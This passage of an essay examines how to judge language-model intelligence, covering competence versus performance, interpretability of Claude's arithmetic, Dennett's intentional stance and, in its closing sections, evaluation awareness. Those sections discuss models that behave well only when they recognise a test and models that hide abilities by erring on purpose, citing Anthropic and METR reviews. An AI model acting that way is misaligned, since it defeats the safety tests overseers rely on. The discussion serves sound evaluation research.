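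The couplet about the rabbit passes the stronger kind of test, since changing the features changed the line. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on how we define the word, and the model looked only one short line ahead. But if thinking is forming ideas, connecting them and judging between them, then holding two candidate words and building a sentence that leads to one of them is at least a small example of it. Block's look-up machine never does this, because its programmers chose the rhyme in advance.

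### Competence and performance

A student who cheats in an exam may do well without knowing the subject, and one who panics may fail despite knowing it. Psychologists describe this as a gap between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

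Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and ability in only one direction when they study language models. If a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it took a shortcut, but if it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight, because researchers overlook causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

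One such cause is an extra demand in the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, you could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or you could check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gave better results. The first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar, which many fluent speakers find difficult.

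Another cause is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more. More recently, the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 revealed an ability that had mostly not shown up in the first test.

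Memorised answers can also hide a model's abilities from behavioural tests. Researchers trained small networks on a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. A network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores on new sums improved once further training had removed those answers. Until then, only inspecting the network could show that it already had the general method.

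Comparing models with people is unfair if the people get more help. In one experiment, people did better than language models at sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". People with this bias judge other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, so they hold mistakes against a machine but not against a person.

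The danger is that a model's defenders can now explain away any failure. For example, researchers found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Critics concluded that the models could not really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which language models did badly. Researchers can test whether this is a good explanation or an excuse by removing the suspected obstacle. If a model solves the scrambled puzzles once it has a tool for counting, then counting was the problem. If it still fails, the critics were probably right. Looking inside the model is a more direct check, when the tools for doing so are good enough.

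A model's successes need the same scrutiny. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums. They also warn against assuming that a method must be inferior because people don't use it, a mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism. In their view, competence depends on whether the method is general.

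Claude's way of adding does well by this standard. It uses a memorised table only for single digits, as most people do, and it uses the same features in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helped the model predict the year of publication in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 should appear in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A list of memorised sums wouldn't help with citations, so the model has learnt something more general, even if it can't describe it.

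### Do the inner workings matter if the behaviour is good enough?

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February, that the behaviour is already good enough to answer yes. The two colleagues are the philosopher David Danks and Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiments.

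They apply the standard we use for people, whom we call intelligent without expecting them to know everything. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they set out three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, enough for a Turing test. The second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and concluded that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

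They also rejected several extra requirements for intelligence. Language models make things up, but people have false memories too. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. Intelligence also doesn't have to work as it does in a human brain, so they would not treat the discovery that Claude adds by an unfamiliar method as evidence against its intelligence.

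This is a strong argument against demanding more of machines than of people, and the proofs of November 2026 make the third level look much closer than it did in February. The argument is weak where it assumes that the same evidence means the same thing for both. As GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory showed, abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a model, so a model's successes support a narrower conclusion unless the tests cover the other abilities too.

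Internal evidence could weaken the case if it showed that most of these successes came from memorised answers or narrow shortcuts, because we would then expect the models to fail on new problems. The four authors accept that this matters, since they consider the objection that models only recombine their training data. But if a model kept solving new problems, they would have no reason to change their minds, whatever researchers found inside it.

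Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc take nearly the opposite view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written two months before the *Nature* article. They accept that language models routinely pass the Turing test, but argue that people and models reach similar answers in very different ways. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to a judgement that reflects the person's values, and find a gap between people and models at each. For example, someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" knows from the speaker's voice and face that it is a threat, while a model given only a transcript may treat it as a neutral remark.

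Some of these gaps are real, since a text-only model has no senses and nothing at stake in being right. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a language model has no beliefs or model of the world and only takes a random walk through a network of words, moving at each step to a likely next one. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because it leaves out how the model computes each word's probability.

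Interpretability research can investigate this, and the results so far count somewhat against the stronger claim. In the Dallas example, the model reached "Austin" partly through a representation of Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used many of the same features for all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. This was a strong intervention, since they had to boost the new features to six times their normal strength, but the result is still hard to explain if the model knows only which words tend to follow which.

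Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the Texas feature is just another statistical pattern. They would then have to explain what a belief about Texas would look like inside a machine. If they answer that no pattern in a computer could be a belief, research can no longer support or refute their claim. Millière and Rathkopf object to such definitions because they make it impossible for a silicon system to have an ability that humans have. Searle would have accepted that consequence for anything that merely runs a program, so these findings would not have changed his mind.

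The evidence is mixed on one of the seven stages, metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack it and have only "forced confidence" in its place. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of simple mechanisms that let Claude distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. But Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows how little it could report about its own methods.

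### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett, who defended the imitation game as a quick probe, also had a theory of what it is to have beliefs and goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, you calculate what the electricity in its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, you rely on what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, you assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what move a sensible player with that goal would make. If your queen is undefended, you can predict, without knowing anything about the program, that the computer will take it.

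Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if this third way of predicting it works reliably and over a wide range of cases, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it *really* believes anything. He also requires the stance to add predictive power that we didn't already have. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't meet this requirement, because we already knew that it wouldn't move.

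By this standard, current language models have some beliefs and goals. If you tell an AI agent to find out why a program crashes, you can predict much of what it will do by assuming that it wants to find the fault and knows how programmers usually look for one. This is much easier than predicting its behaviour from a trillion parameters.

The stance makes successful prediction the standard, so internal evidence matters only if it improves the predictions, as it sometimes would. For example, Claude says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. If it did, its most natural mistake would be forgetting to carry, which gives 85. If it instead combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, an estimate that is too high should sometimes give 105. Someone who believed Claude's explanation would not expect that answer.

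Critics of Dennett object that a system such as a look-up machine could be predictable in this way without having anything inside that deserves to be called belief. Dennett could borrow Shieber's reply and add that anything small enough to build must have some organised way of representing the world. If so, he and Block would seldom disagree about an actual machine, even though they disagree about what a mind is.

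A harder case for the stance is when two sets of goals lead to the same predictions. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants to look helpful while it is being tested will behave identically in every test they recognise. Their goals lead to different behaviour only outside those tests, where the consequences may be real.

### Good conduct in a test

Developers run safety tests to find out what a model is disposed to do, such as whether it would lie to its users or sabotage work it was given. Good conduct in a test is evidence of a good disposition, roughly as performance is evidence of competence, but the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

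How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a badly disposed model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of its tests, it has only about 1 chance in 38,000 of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. If it recognises half, the chance is about 1 in 170, so a clean record is still strong evidence against a bad disposition. But if it recognises 95% of them, its chance of a clean record is 61%, and the record tells us very little. (These figures are invented, and they assume that each test is independent. In practice, the tests that a model fails to recognise may all be of one kind.)

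Anthropic has to make this sort of inference about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning goals or tendencies that the developers did not intend. The argument relies partly on tests of how the models behave, but also on how they were trained and on experience with earlier models. One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

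METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because their training had given them good dispositions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

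So the reviewers relied more on what the models could not do than on how well they had behaved. This is sensible, since it is usually harder to fake an ability than a good character. But a model can hide an ability, as Turing's imaginary machine did when it got its sums wrong on purpose. Anthropic must therefore also argue that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, had similarly accepted that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

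Internal evidence can help here because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5.2 for this. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity during automated safety tests, and a judge rated the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

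The figure does not show whether the model would have behaved worse if it had believed the test situations were real. Believing they were tests might not have changed its important choices, or might even have made it less careful because nothing seemed to be at stake. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. Researchers could measure it as Lindsey and colleagues tested the rhymes, by suppressing the features that represent being in a test and running the same tests again. If the model still behaved well, its record would be much better evidence of its disposition. If it behaved worse, the developers would have learnt something they could not have found by running more of the original tests.
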